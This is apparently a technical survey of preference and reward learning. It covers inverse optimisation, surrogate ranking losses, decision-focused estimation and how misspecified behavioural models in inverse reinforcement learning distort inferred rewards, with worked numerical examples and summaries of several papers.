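Predictions can converge while the parameters remain unknown. Suppose a shopper can carry 6 kg, the shop sells at most 4 kg of rice per customer, and the only other food is beans. A shopper who values a kilogram of rice more than a kilogram of beans, and beans more than nothing, buys 4 kg of rice and 2 kg of beans. The purchase is the same whether rice is worth slightly more than beans or a hundred times more, so observing a thousand identical trips narrows down the relative values no further than observing one.

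This matters only when the situation changes. Suppose the shopper now has €8, rice costs €2 a kilogram, and beans cost €1 a kilogram. If rice is worth less than twice as much as beans per kilogram, the best purchase is 2 kg of rice and 4 kg of beans. If it is worth more than twice as much, the best purchase is 4 kg of rice and no beans. The analyst predicted every earlier trip perfectly but cannot tell which of these the shopper will buy.

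In *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) prove a general version of this. If a person minimises a linear function over a bounded region with flat sides, and its weights come from a continuous distribution, the best decision is a unique corner with probability one. The weights that make that corner optimal form a cone of full dimension, and repeated observations of the same decision cannot narrow this cone.

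Their method therefore fits one decision to all the observations and reports the whole cone. With K observations, the expected distance between the estimated and true decisions is at most 2σ/√K, where σ² is the average squared size of the noise. Fitting one decision instead of K is also much faster. With 50 variables and 10,000 observations, the median run took 8 milliseconds, while the standard mixed-integer formulation hit its time limit at 100 observations.

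Reporting the cone is better than reporting a single objective from it, because a single objective would suggest more certainty than the data support. To narrow the cone, the analyst needs to see the person decide under different constraints.

### When log loss ranks the options badly

Analysts often minimise one loss as a surrogate for another that is too hard to minimise. A developer training a reward model wants it to misrank as few pairs as possible, but the number of misranked pairs jumps as the scores change, so the developer minimises the log loss instead. This would work if the scores could fit each pair separately, because the fitted probability would then be above 50% exactly when the true one is. When the class of scores is restricted, the scores that minimise the log loss can misrank more pairs than others in the class, even with unlimited data.

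The person in the building without a lift has log-odds of 1.0 for the first floor over the ground floor and 0.5 for the ground floor over the third. With an even mix of the two comparisons, minimizing the log loss gives a weight of about −0.05 per floor. Any negative weight gets 55% of the person's answers wrong and any positive weight only 45%, so the fitted weight has the wrong sign if the goal is to get the fewest answers wrong.

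Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, study guarantees for restricted classes, which take the form

(R − R*) + M ≤ Γ[(R_Φ − R*_Φ) + M_Φ]

R is the ranking error, the share of answers that the fitted scores contradict, and R* is the lowest ranking error any member of the class can achieve. R_Φ and R*_Φ are the corresponding values of the surrogate loss, and Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0. M and M_Φ are the minimisability gaps for the two losses. Each gap is the lowest average loss a single member can achieve across all pairs, minus the average loss if the analyst could pick the best member for each pair separately. When the class is unrestricted, both gaps are zero, and minimising the surrogate loss also minimises the ranking error.

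In the floor example, M_Φ is 0.069 and M is 0.12. At the minimum of the log loss, R_Φ − R*_Φ is zero but M_Φ remains, so the right side of the bound is Γ(0.069). The bound holds here with Γ(t) = √(2t), which allows the share of answers the fit contradicts to be up to 25 percentage points higher than for the best member of the class. The actual difference is 11 points.

Mohri and Zhong also prove that no informative bound of this form holds for every data distribution if the class has three properties typical of neural networks. It can rank any single pair correctly, it contains the function that scores every response zero, and for some pairs all its members give the two responses nearly equal scores. The proof puts all the data on one such pair. If no member can separate the two scores by more than 0.01, the zero function has a log loss of 0.693, close to the lowest possible loss of 0.688,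 yet it fails to rank the pair. As the largest possible separation shrinks, the difference in log loss vanishes but the ranking error remains.

This result is limited to models that come close to the minimum, since a model at the exact minimum would rank that pair correctly. The responses in such a pair may also be near-synonyms, so their order hardly matters. The floor example is more worrying because the fit is wrong at the exact minimum. As a remedy, Mohri and Zhong change the training loss to require a margin between the two scores, with larger margins for responses that differ more in meaning. They report that the resulting models' answers won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons.

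### Fitting for the decision

Even parameters that minimize ranking error may not lead to the best decision. In the floor example, positive weights contradict fewer answers but lead to recommending the floor the person likes least. An analyst who only has to recommend one of the three floors should therefore choose a negative weight. Decision-focused estimation applies this principle generally, choosing parameters by the quality of the decisions they lead to.

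Its advantages and drawbacks are easiest to see when there is only one number to decide. Suppose a traveller must decide how many minutes to allow for a bus, and each minute late is as bad as nine minutes early. The best allowance is the wait that only one bus in ten exceeds. The analyst assumes that waits are exponentially distributed with mean μ, which would make the best allowance μ ln 10, or about 2.3μ.

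In fact, a bus comes exactly every ten minutes and the traveller arrives at random, so waits are spread evenly between zero and ten minutes. Maximum likelihood correctly estimates the mean as five minutes, but the fitted model then gives an allowance of 11.5 minutes, longer than any possible wait. An analyst who instead picks the μ with the lowest average loss in the data gets μ ≈ 3.9. This underestimates the mean but gives an allowance of nine minutes, which is the best possible. If each minute of arriving early adds one unit of loss, the average loss per trip is 4.5 units with the nine-minute allowance and 6.5 with the 11.5-minute allowance.

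When the model is correct, the ranking reverses and maximum likelihood does better than the decision-focused fit. Suppose waits really are exponential with a mean of five minutes, and the analyst has observed 100 of them. Both methods converge to an allowance of 11.5 minutes, but the standard error is about 1.2 minutes with maximum likelihood and 1.5 with the decision-focused fit. This estimation error adds about 0.13 units to the average loss per trip with maximum likelihood and 0.23 with the decision-focused fit. The decision-focused fit is less precise because it uses only the 90th percentile of the sample, while maximum likelihood uses the length of every wait.

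The same argument applies to smooth decision problems in general. Near the best decision, the loss in value grows with the squared error in the parameters. When the model is correct, no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples than maximum likelihood.

When the model is slightly wrong, the better method depends on the amount of data. If the model's error moves the bus allowance by one minute, maximum likelihood loses about 0.1 units per trip, however many waits the analyst observes. The decision-focused fit loses about 9/n units per trip because of its extra variance, where n is the number of observed waits, so it becomes the better method after roughly 90 waits.

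This method is hard to apply to preferences. Ahmadi and colleagues note that decision-focused learning observes the costs, whereas inverse optimisation observes only the decisions. The bus analyst knows the cost of lateness to the traveller, but an analyst trying to find out what a person wants cannot calculate how good a recommendation is for that person, because the calculation requires the unknown utility function. The analyst would need a separate measure of how well past decisions turned out, such as the person's later satisfaction, and that measure could also be wrong.

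### Imitating long sequences

The log loss can also lead to decisions that get worse as a task gets longer. Suppose a robot learns a task of H steps by imitation. Every action is right in 99% of the demonstrations, and the other 1% are mirror-image recordings in which every action is wrong. The robot's model has one parameter, the probability κ of a wrong action, and treats the steps as independent.

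The log loss is lowest when κ equals the overall share of wrong actions, 1%. The robot then completes an H-step task without a mistake with probability 0.99^H, which is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. The demonstrator does so 99% of the time, however long the task is.

The family contains a much better policy, κ = 0, under which the robot never makes a mistake and matches 99% of the demonstrations however long they are. But this policy gives the mirror-image recordings a probability of zero, so its log loss is infinite. Minimising log loss therefore selects a policy that spreads the wrong actions from a few bad demonstrations over all the demonstrations.

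The problem comes from misspecification, not from the length of the demonstrations alone. If the demonstrator really made independent mistakes in 1% of steps, only 37% of 100-step demonstrations would be flawless, but the robot would still do exactly as well as the demonstrator.

A loss that limits the influence of any single demonstration avoids the problem. One such loss is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the robot and the demonstrator assign to any set of sequences. It is lowest when κ is about 0.01/H, and the robot then completes the task without a mistake 99% of the time at any length. For realistic tasks, this distance is much harder to estimate than the log loss, which needs only the probability of each step, because it compares whole sequences and a long sequence rarely occurs twice.

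## Inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong behavioural model

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour in problems where each action affects what happens next, so the analyst needs a model of how people plan as well as how they choose. If that model is right, unlimited data determine the reward up to a known class of equivalents. A reward fitted with a wrong model may still reproduce the person's behaviour, but maximising it can lead to the wrong action once circumstances change. Even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can cause this.

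### Three models of behaviour

IRL usually describes the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions a, transition probabilities τ(s′|s, a) for the next state, a reward R(s, a, s′) for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over all steps t, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

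Suppose a student can either watch a film tonight, which gives a reward of 1 immediately, or study, which gives no reward tonight but leads to a reward of 1.5 from an exam tomorrow. With γ = 0.9, Q* is 1 for the film and 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 for studying.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the three most common behavioural models:

- An optimal agent takes only actions with the highest Q*, so the student always studies.
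- A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ*(s,a)). With β = 1, the student studies 59% of the time.
- A maximum causal entropy (MCE) agent maximises the expected return plus a bonus at each step, equal to α times the entropy of its action probabilities. The entropy is larger the more random the choice.

For a single choice, the last two models agree if β = 1/α. They differ over a sequence because an MCE agent also values states in which several actions are good. Suppose one action leads to a state where the best of three follow-up actions is worth 1 and the others −10, while a second action leads to a state where all three are worth 0.5. With α = 1 and almost no discounting, the MCE agent takes the second action 65% of the time, although the first is better for someone who plans well. This behaviour is plausible for people who avoid plans that one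 mistake would ruin, such as a train journey with tight connections.

### What a correct model recovers

Suppose the states and actions are finite, every state keeps occurring, and the analyst knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and β. As the data grow, the action frequencies in each state converge to the person's policy. For a Boltzmann-rational person,

ln π(a|s) − ln π(b|s) = β[Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)]

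so the analyst learns Q* up to one unknown constant c(s) for each state. The expected reward of a step is

E[R(s, a, s′)] = Q*(s, a) − γE[max Q*(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Different constants add c(s) − γE[c(s′)] to this reward without changing the policy, so no amount of data can determine them.

This freedom is called potential shaping. Writing Φ for −c, it replaces the reward with

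R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the discounted −Φ(s₁) from the second, and later steps cancel in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the actions. If Φ is −10 for the exam and zero elsewhere, studying has a reward of −9 and the exam a reward of 11.5. The discounted total is −9 + 0.9 × 11.5 = 1.35, so the student behaves exactly as before.

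A second freedom arises because only an action's expected reward matters. Suppose a commuter can take a bus worth 5 or a train that is on time with probability 0.9. A commuter who values a punctual train at 10 and a late one at −30 expects 6 from the train, and so does a commuter who values both at 6. Skalse and Abate call this freedom S′-redistribution, after the random next state S′.

Skalse and colleagues (2022) proved that the Boltzmann and MCE models determine the reward up to exactly these two freedoms. Skalse and Abate add that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. A consistent estimator based on either model therefore recovers the true ranking of policies. An optimal person's behaviour, by contrast, reveals only which policies are best. For example, the student who always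 studies would do so whether the exam was worth 1.5 or 100.

The class of reward functions that fit equally well is large. With 100 states and four actions, a policy provides 300 independent log-odds, while a reward function that may depend on the next state has 40,000 entries. The estimate converges to this class, and some other feature of the algorithm, such as a penalty on large rewards, determines which member it returns.

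The members agree only in the environment where the analyst observed the person. If the train's probability of being on time falls to 0.8, the first commuter expects 2 from it and takes the bus, while the second still expects 6 and takes the train. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however slight, the class contains rewards that rank policies in almost opposite orders. The same holds for any change in the discount factor if actions can affect the next state. So the usual guarantee does not cover new environments even when the behavioural model is correct.

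### Imitation without the right reward

Many IRL methods assume a linear reward θ·φ(s, a), where φ is a list of features. Let μ(π) be the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π. Suppose the analyst fits the MCE model with α = 1 by maximum likelihood, weighting the log-likelihood of step t by γᵗ. In this model, ln π_θ(a|s) is the value of the action minus the value of the state, both including the entropy bonus. Adding these differences along a path cancels the values of all the later states, which leaves

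E[Σₜ γᵗ ln π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)] = θ·μ(demonstrator) − E[V_θ(s₀)]

where V_θ(s₀) is the value of the starting state. The slope of E[V_θ(s₀)] with respect to θ is μ(π_θ), so at any finite maximum

μ(π_θ) = μ(demonstrator)

The fitted policy and the demonstrator have the same average features. This is the sequential version of the condition a logit satisfies for rent and commute. The derivation assumes that the transition probabilities and discount factor are correct, but not that the demonstrator is an MCE agent.

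If the true reward is linear in the same features, the fitted policy therefore earns exactly as much true reward as the demonstrator, even if θ is wrong. Suppose a person would rather not eat cake, which has a true reward of −1, but gives in on 70% of evenings. The fitted weight on cake is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, which has the wrong sign. The fitted policy also eats cake on 70% of evenings, so it earns −0.7 per evening, as the person does. An agent that fully optimises the fitted reward eats cake every evening and earns −1.

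Feature matching thus supports imitation, but it doesn't justify using the reward to advise the person or asking a more capable agent to maximise it. Skalse and Abate make the same distinction and focus on uses beyond imitation, where the reward has to reflect what the person wants.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. Let f be the analyst's model and g the way the person really behaves. If the true reward is R*, the analyst observes the policy g(R*) and, with unlimited data, settles on some reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). The model f is robust to misspecification with g if:

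1. Whenever f(R_H) = g(R*), the rewards R_H and R* are equivalent.
2. The model f can produce every policy that g can produce.
3. Any two rewards that produce the same policy under f are equivalent.
4. The functions f and g are different, so there is some misspecification.

Two reward functions are weakly equivalent if they have the same optimal policies, and strongly equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Both definitions hold the transition probabilities and discount factor fixed.

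A lemma characterises every harmless error. If f satisfies condition 3, it is robust to g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some transformation t that maps every reward to an equivalent one. This means the person must behave as the assumed model predicts for some reward equivalent to their own. The lemma gives these results for the three standard models.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
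|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking is not recoverable even without errors |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best actions are the most likely ones in every state and no action has zero probability | Only a wrong β |
| MCE | The person acts like an MCE agent whose reward has the same optimal policies as their own | Only a wrong α |

The Boltzmann model is the most robust to misspecification. Its fit reproduces the observed policy, so the action with the highest fitted value in each state is the one the person takes most often. If that is also the best action, the fitted reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward. A person who takes the best action 90% of the time, whatever the stakes, meets this condition. But the fit misestimates how much is at stake in each state, as the earlier logit misestimated the trade-off between rent and commute, so it can misrank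 suboptimal policies.

A maximum causal entropy (MCE) agent does not always meet the condition. In the example with three follow-up actions, the agent chooses the second action 65% of the time, so an analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the second action is better. Both models describe noisy optimisation, but mistaking one for the other can change the recommended action.

A wrong β or α is harmless because it only rescales the fitted reward. Skalse and Abate argue that other models are likely to tolerate such errors too. They prove that if a continuous model's predictions never depended on the scale of the reward, it would predict the same policy for every reward. The predictions of any useful continuous model must therefore depend on scale for at least some rewards.

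### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, because the class of equivalent rewards depends on both.

Suppose the student's discount factor is 0.9 but the analyst assumes 0.95. The student's choices imply that studying is worth 1.35, so if the film is worth 1 and studying has an immediate reward of 0, the analyst infers an exam value of 1.35/0.95 = 1.42. This is close to the true value of 1.5, and studying is still better than the film when the inferred reward is used with the true discount factor. But the analyst could just as well infer that studying has an immediate reward of −9.5 and the exam is worth 11.42. Studying is then still worth 1.35 at a discount factor of 0.95, but only 0.78 at 0.9, which is less than the film.

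In general, let γ̂ be the assumed discount factor. Potential shaping with γ̂ has no effect on behaviour at γ̂, but at the true γ it changes the return of a path by

−Φ(s₀) + (γ̂ − γ) Σₜ γᵗΦ(sₜ₊₁)

The second part adds reward for visiting states where (γ̂ − γ)Φ is positive. A large enough Φ makes this part outweigh the true reward, however small the gap between γ̂ and γ.

The guarantee still fails if the rewards are compared at the assumed discount factor γ̂. The analyst's candidate rewards then all have the same optimal policies, but the student's true reward could be any member of a class built with the true discount factor γ, and the members of that class differ in their optimal policies at γ̂. No single fitted reward can therefore be equivalent to every true reward that is consistent with the behaviour.

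Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem through S′-redistribution. Suppose the first commuter knows that the train is on time with probability 0.8, but the analyst believes the probability is 0.9. The commuter expects 2 from the train and usually takes the bus. Under the analyst's probabilities, valuing a punctual train at −8 and a late one at 92 also gives an expected value of 2. At the true probability, those values make the train worth 12, so it ranks above the bus under the inferred reward.

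The proofs need a class of rewards that includes implausible ones, such as a reward under which a commuter loves late trains, so restricting the class might avoid the problem. Skalse and Abate note that if only one transition can have a non-zero reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal, so an error in it may be harmless. But it is hard to find a restriction that excludes the implausible rewards and keeps the true one. In the film example, knowing that studying carries no penalty is enough, but people often find studying unpleasant.

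The two errors also cancel if the analyst plans in the original environment with the same wrong assumptions. At 0.95, every reward in the fitted Boltzmann class makes studying the better choice, because the fit reproduces the student's policy and the student studies more than half the time. The recommendations may get worse if the analyst later corrects the discount factor or gets better information about the trains but keeps the fitted reward.

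### Measuring the error

Skalse and Abate (2024) show that the learnt reward can rank policies in an order far from the right one even when the assumed discount factor and transition probabilities are nearly right. They had presumed otherwise in 2023. Their paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaces the yes-or-no test of equivalence with a distance between rewards.

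Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how differently two rewards rank policies. R and 1,000R are far apart but rank policies identically, while 0.001R and −0.001R are very close but rank them in opposite orders. The STARC distance first finds the reward with the smallest Euclidean length among all those that differ from R by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, then scales it to length 1. The distance between two rewards is half the Euclidean distance between their scaled versions. It is 0 exactly when the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance also guarantees that an agent that optimises one reward loses little as measured by the other.

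The definition of robustness now allows a distance of up to ε where it previously required equivalence. If the discount factor or the transition probabilities contain any error, the standard models are not robust in this sense for any ε below 0.5. The result for the discount factor also requires that actions can affect the next state. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a 60-degree angle between the two canonical rewards. Skalse and Abate call such rewards nearly orthogonal, but by their definition orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart.

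These worst-case results show that some pair of true and fitted rewards lies this far apart, but they do not show how often an algorithm would return such a reward. From the formula above, the extra return from a wrong discount factor is at most |γ̂ − γ| × max|Φ|/(1 − γ), apart from the constant −Φ(s₀), so limiting Φ limits the extra return. For the same error in the discount factor, the bound is larger when agents are more patient. With γ = 0.99 and an error of only 0.005, it is half of max|Φ|.

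The same paper describes all the errors that the Boltzmann and MCE models tolerate up to a given ε. The person has to behave as the assumed model would for a reward within ε of their own. For ε = 0.1, this allows changes to the reward of up to about 20% of the length of its canonical form, in addition to any changes that preserve the ranking. (This figure comes from the longer 2024 paper and follows from the definition of the distance. The formula in the shorter paper gives 10%.)

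Skalse and Abate also ask whether a small change in the observed policy can cause a large error in the inferred reward, since an analyst with finite data can only approximate the policy. They prove that a model is robust to small changes exactly when it maps distant rewards to clearly different policies. No continuous model does this for all rewards. For example, a Boltzmann-rational student with β = 1 studies 50.025% of the time if studying is better than the film by 0.001, and 49.975% of the time if it is worse by 0.001, so opposite preferences produce almost the same behaviour.

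This result is less alarming than the one about discount factors, because it concerns people whose preferences are weak relative to the noise in their choices. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the problem in the proof arises only near the zero reward, and suggest requiring rewards to have a minimum size. This minimum must apply to the canonical reward, because a reward can be large in total and still consist almost entirely of potential shaping. If the canonical reward has both a minimum and a maximum size, a small enough change in a Boltzmann policy can cause only a small error in the reward.

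### When no reward fits the behaviour

Condition 2 requires that the assumed model can produce every policy the person might follow. The versions with distances and with restricted classes of rewards keep this condition. Without it, Skalse and Abate consider the outcome undefined, because the outcome depends on how the algorithm handles data that its model rules out.

If every transition can have its own reward, condition 2 excludes few policies, because the Boltzmann and MCE models can then reproduce any policy that gives each action a positive probability. But practical IRL often uses a handful of features, and few human policies fit such a model exactly. A maximum likelihood estimate then converges to the population minimiser, which the theorems don't cover. A model that fails condition 2 is by definition not robust, however good the population minimiser is.

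Suppose the cake eater gives in on 70% of evenings after a bad day and on 20% after a good one, and the analyst's model has a single weight for cake. No weight reproduces both percentages. Feature matching makes the fitted probability equal the overall average. If half the days are bad, the average is 45% and the weight converges to −0.20. If 80% are bad, the average is 60% and the weight converges to 0.41. The analyst infers a dislike of cake in the first case and a liking for it in the second, even though the person's habits are the same.

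As in the commute example, the estimator's limit depends on how often each situation occurs. In IRL, however, the person's own actions partly determine which states come up, so the analyst has less control over these frequencies, and a change in the person's circumstances can look like a change in their values. Skalse and Abate's analysis would have to include state frequencies to cover such cases.

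### Reward or irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's reward from the behavioural model, even if the analyst favours simple explanations. If they are right, an analyst can't avoid a wrong behavioural model just by learning the model and the reward together from behaviour.

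They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. Suppose someone always eats cake after bad days and never after good ones. Four explanations fit perfectly:

- The person is fully rational and wants cake exactly when they eat it.
- The person always does the opposite of what would be best for them, and wants cake exactly when they don't eat it.
- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
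- The person wants to be healthy but has little self-control after a bad day.

A preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose the last explanation, which most people would find the most natural, and may count against it. The first three require little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so they are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. The last also has to describe a goal and a weakness that together produce the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation can't supply.

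One reply is that the argument seems to prove too much, because it would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain observations by combining laws with initial conditions. They could attribute everything to the initial conditions, but they don't, because a few laws account for many observations more briefly than a list would. Similarly, a reward that records each action gets longer as the analyst sees the person in more situations, while a description of a stable goal and a stable weakness does not. This weakens the case for the first and third explanations, but it does not help against reversal. For any planner and reward, the opposite reward with a planner that reverses its input gives the same behaviour in every possible situation and is only slightly more complicated.

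A second reply is to accept the theorem and use other evidence. If the analyst knows what the person wants in some tasks, for example because someone gave the person instructions, the analyst can work out from those tasks how the person plans and apply that planner elsewhere. This rules out reversal as long as people plan the same way in both kinds of task. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. Most IRL work takes the simpler approach of assuming that people are roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call for this kind of assumption, but it would be wrong about the person who regrets eating cake on 70% of evenings.

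### Nearly correct dynamics

Some results do limit the harm from an inexact model of the environment. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* gives such a bound for comparisons between trajectories with hidden states, as opposed to demonstrations. The analyst uses the estimated dynamics to compute the probability of each hidden state, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to features based on those probabilities. With d reward weights and n comparisons, the error in the weights is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most

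C₁√(d/n) + C₂ε/√ζ + C₃√ζ

The first term is ordinary sampling error. In the second, ε bounds the average error in the hidden-state probabilities. The constant ζ is part of the norm that measures the error, and keeps the norm meaningful in directions the comparisons barely cover. The theorem sets ζ roughly in proportion to ε, so the last two terms shrink like √ε.

More comparisons reduce only the first term. Once their number exceeds the order of 1/ε, the analyst gains more by improving the dynamics model. Halving the remaining terms requires hidden-state probabilities about four times as accurate. The constants C₁ and C₂ can be very large because they are inversely proportional to the slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible utility gap. A gap of 10 multiplies them by about 22,000, and longer trajectories allow larger gaps.

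Errors in the hidden-state probabilities could also build up over time. The proof rules this out by assuming that the environment quickly forgets its past. Let p be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two hidden states under the same action, and q the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. The condition is

(1 − p)(4 − 3q) < 1

If q is 0.5, for example, p must exceed 0.6. Nearly deterministic environments fail this test.

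The bound also assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reward is linear in known features, and that the true dynamics belong to the fitted family. The "model mismatch" is therefore an estimation error that more data on the dynamics can reduce. The result is an upper bound, so the actual error may be smaller.

This looks more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's result, in which any error in the transition probabilities could ruin the inference. One reason is that a judge compares two trajectories that have already happened, so wrong dynamics distort only the analyst's reconstruction of them. In IRL, wrong dynamics also distort what the analyst thinks the person expected from the actions they rejected. The other reason is that the bound assumes a limit on the size of the reward weights and gives almost no weight to directions that the comparisons don't cover. In a direction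 they don't cover at all, dividing the last term by √ζ gives a constant at least as large as the limit on the weights, so the theorem adds nothing to what the analyst had already assumed.

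## Experiments with wrong models of the human

The theorems in the previous section show how badly a wrong behavioural model can mislead an analyst, but not how often it does. Between 2017 and 2023, several groups studied this by experiment. Most of them chose a reward, simulated a person who pursued it in some biased way, fitted a reward with a different behavioural model, and measured the damage. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that they simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward, and anyone who infers it has to assume a behavioural model first.

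### Closed cafés and late papers

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans list things that an analyst can misunderstand about a person:

- What the person can do. If the analyst wrongly thinks an action was available, the person will seem to have avoided it on purpose.
- What the person knows. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed will seem to have wanted a walk, if the analyst assumes they knew the opening hours.
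- What the person is planning. Studying every evening looks like a pleasure if the data stop before the exam.

Even deciding what counts as an action requires assumptions. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, the blow may reveal nothing about the pilot's values, and no one can tell from a video whether it does.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing it brings a reward R, which shrinks slightly with each day of delay. A rational person would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last possible day. After six days, an analyst who assumes that she is rational apart from random noise is very confident that R is less than 1, meaning that the paper isn't worth the effort to her. When she finally writes it, the analyst's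 estimate of R returns roughly to where it began, because under this model the whole sequence can only be explained as very noisy behaviour. An analyst whose model allows for hyperbolic discounting, which gives immediate effort extra weight, never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care about finishing.

### Nearly correct models

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct behavioural model leads to a nearly correct reward estimate. They measured the model's error as the KL divergence from the person's action probabilities to the assumed ones.

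In the worst case, a small error in the model of the human can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any dataset from a problem with continuous actions, one can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and under every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameter exceeds half its largest possible value.

In one example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and gets a reward of a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), which favours high numbers if θ is near 1 and low numbers if θ is near 0. The person is Boltzmann-rational, except that if θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than the Boltzmann model predicts to pick a number in one tiny interval. Suppose this interval surrounds 0.99 and an analyst using the Boltzmann model sees the person pick 0.99. The analyst infers that θ is near 1, but someone who knew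 about the exception would infer that it is below 0.001.

If the interval is a trillionth wide, the divergence is only about 0.01, because the person picks a number from it less than once in a thousand choices. The analyst will therefore rarely see the misleading choice. Hong and colleagues concede that the construction is adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice.

They also prove a reassuring result. Suppose the log-probability of every action is a strongly concave function of θ, with curvature of at least c. Then

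E[‖θ̂ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × KL(person ‖ assumed model)

where the divergence is an average over the states the person visits, at the true reward. With unlimited data, the proof is short. Because of the curvature, the expected loss at θ* exceeds its minimum by at least (c/2)‖θ† − θ*‖². The excess is also at most the divergence at θ*, since the expected loss is a constant plus a divergence, which cannot be negative.

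Hong and colleagues call this bound linear, but it applies to the squared error, so halving the guaranteed error requires reducing the divergence to a quarter. They also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause, but this bound is very loose. For the student with a discount factor of 0.9 and the analyst who assumes 0.95, their formula gives an upper bound of 60, while the actual divergence is below 0.001.

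This result seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, who found that any error in the discount factor could ruin the inference. The results differ because of the curvature condition. Potential shaping changes the reward without changing any action probability, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the condition fails. Hong and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the behaviour identifies the reward.

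Each of their experiments had one unknown number to infer. In three gridworlds, it was the value of a distant goal. Simulated people could walk to the goal or stop at a waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava, and their moves went astray 30% of the time. Some people underestimated this risk and others discounted the future too heavily, but the analyst assumed neither bias. The error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, when simulated pilots misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to fly and the unknown number was the pad's position.

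Ten people also played Lunar Lander. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before flying far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the ten players and treated it as the true human behaviour. Their assumed models were mixtures of this policy and a nearly optimal one. The error in the inferred position shrank as the mixture gave more weight to the imitation policy.

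This is encouraging, but the mixtures move directly towards the true behaviour, where the error must be zero. Researchers who refine a behavioural model in practice don't know which changes will bring it closer to the true behaviour. A refinement could fix one bias and expose another that had been cancelling it out.

### Irrational people who reveal more

Chan and colleagues simulated eight departures from rationality by changing parts of the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Their simulated people included optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and myopic planners, who look only a few steps ahead. The main tests used 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards each. They measured the log loss of the analyst's posterior, which is low when the posterior gives the true reward a high probability.

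When the analyst treated these biases as Boltzmann noise, the inference could be worse than ignoring the data and keeping the prior. In one gridworld, a myopic person walks to a nearby reward because the better one is too far away for them to consider. Under the Boltzmann model, this is evidence that the nearby reward is about as good as the distant one.

In many cases, the analyst could do better by knowing the type of bias, even without knowing its strength. Even a model with the wrong kind of myopia worked better than one with Boltzmann noise, for instance when the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead and the analyst assumed a low discount factor.

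When the analyst knew the bias exactly, a biased person's actions could reveal more about their reward than a rational person's. With 30 observed steps, Chan and colleagues found this for every bias except loss aversion, when each bias was set to the most informative strength they tried. A rational person may act the same way under many different rewards, so the analyst can't tell those rewards apart.

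One driving simulation used four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed, among other things. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way under all four. Among drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, and the rest merged.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained (maximum 1.39) | Similarity of inferred and true weights | True reward earned by using the inferred weights |
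|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The most short-sighted driver gives the analyst about as much information as narrowing the four rewards down to two would. The three-step driver produced the most accurate weights, but the car earned more with the weights from the five-step driver.

### Learning the bias from data

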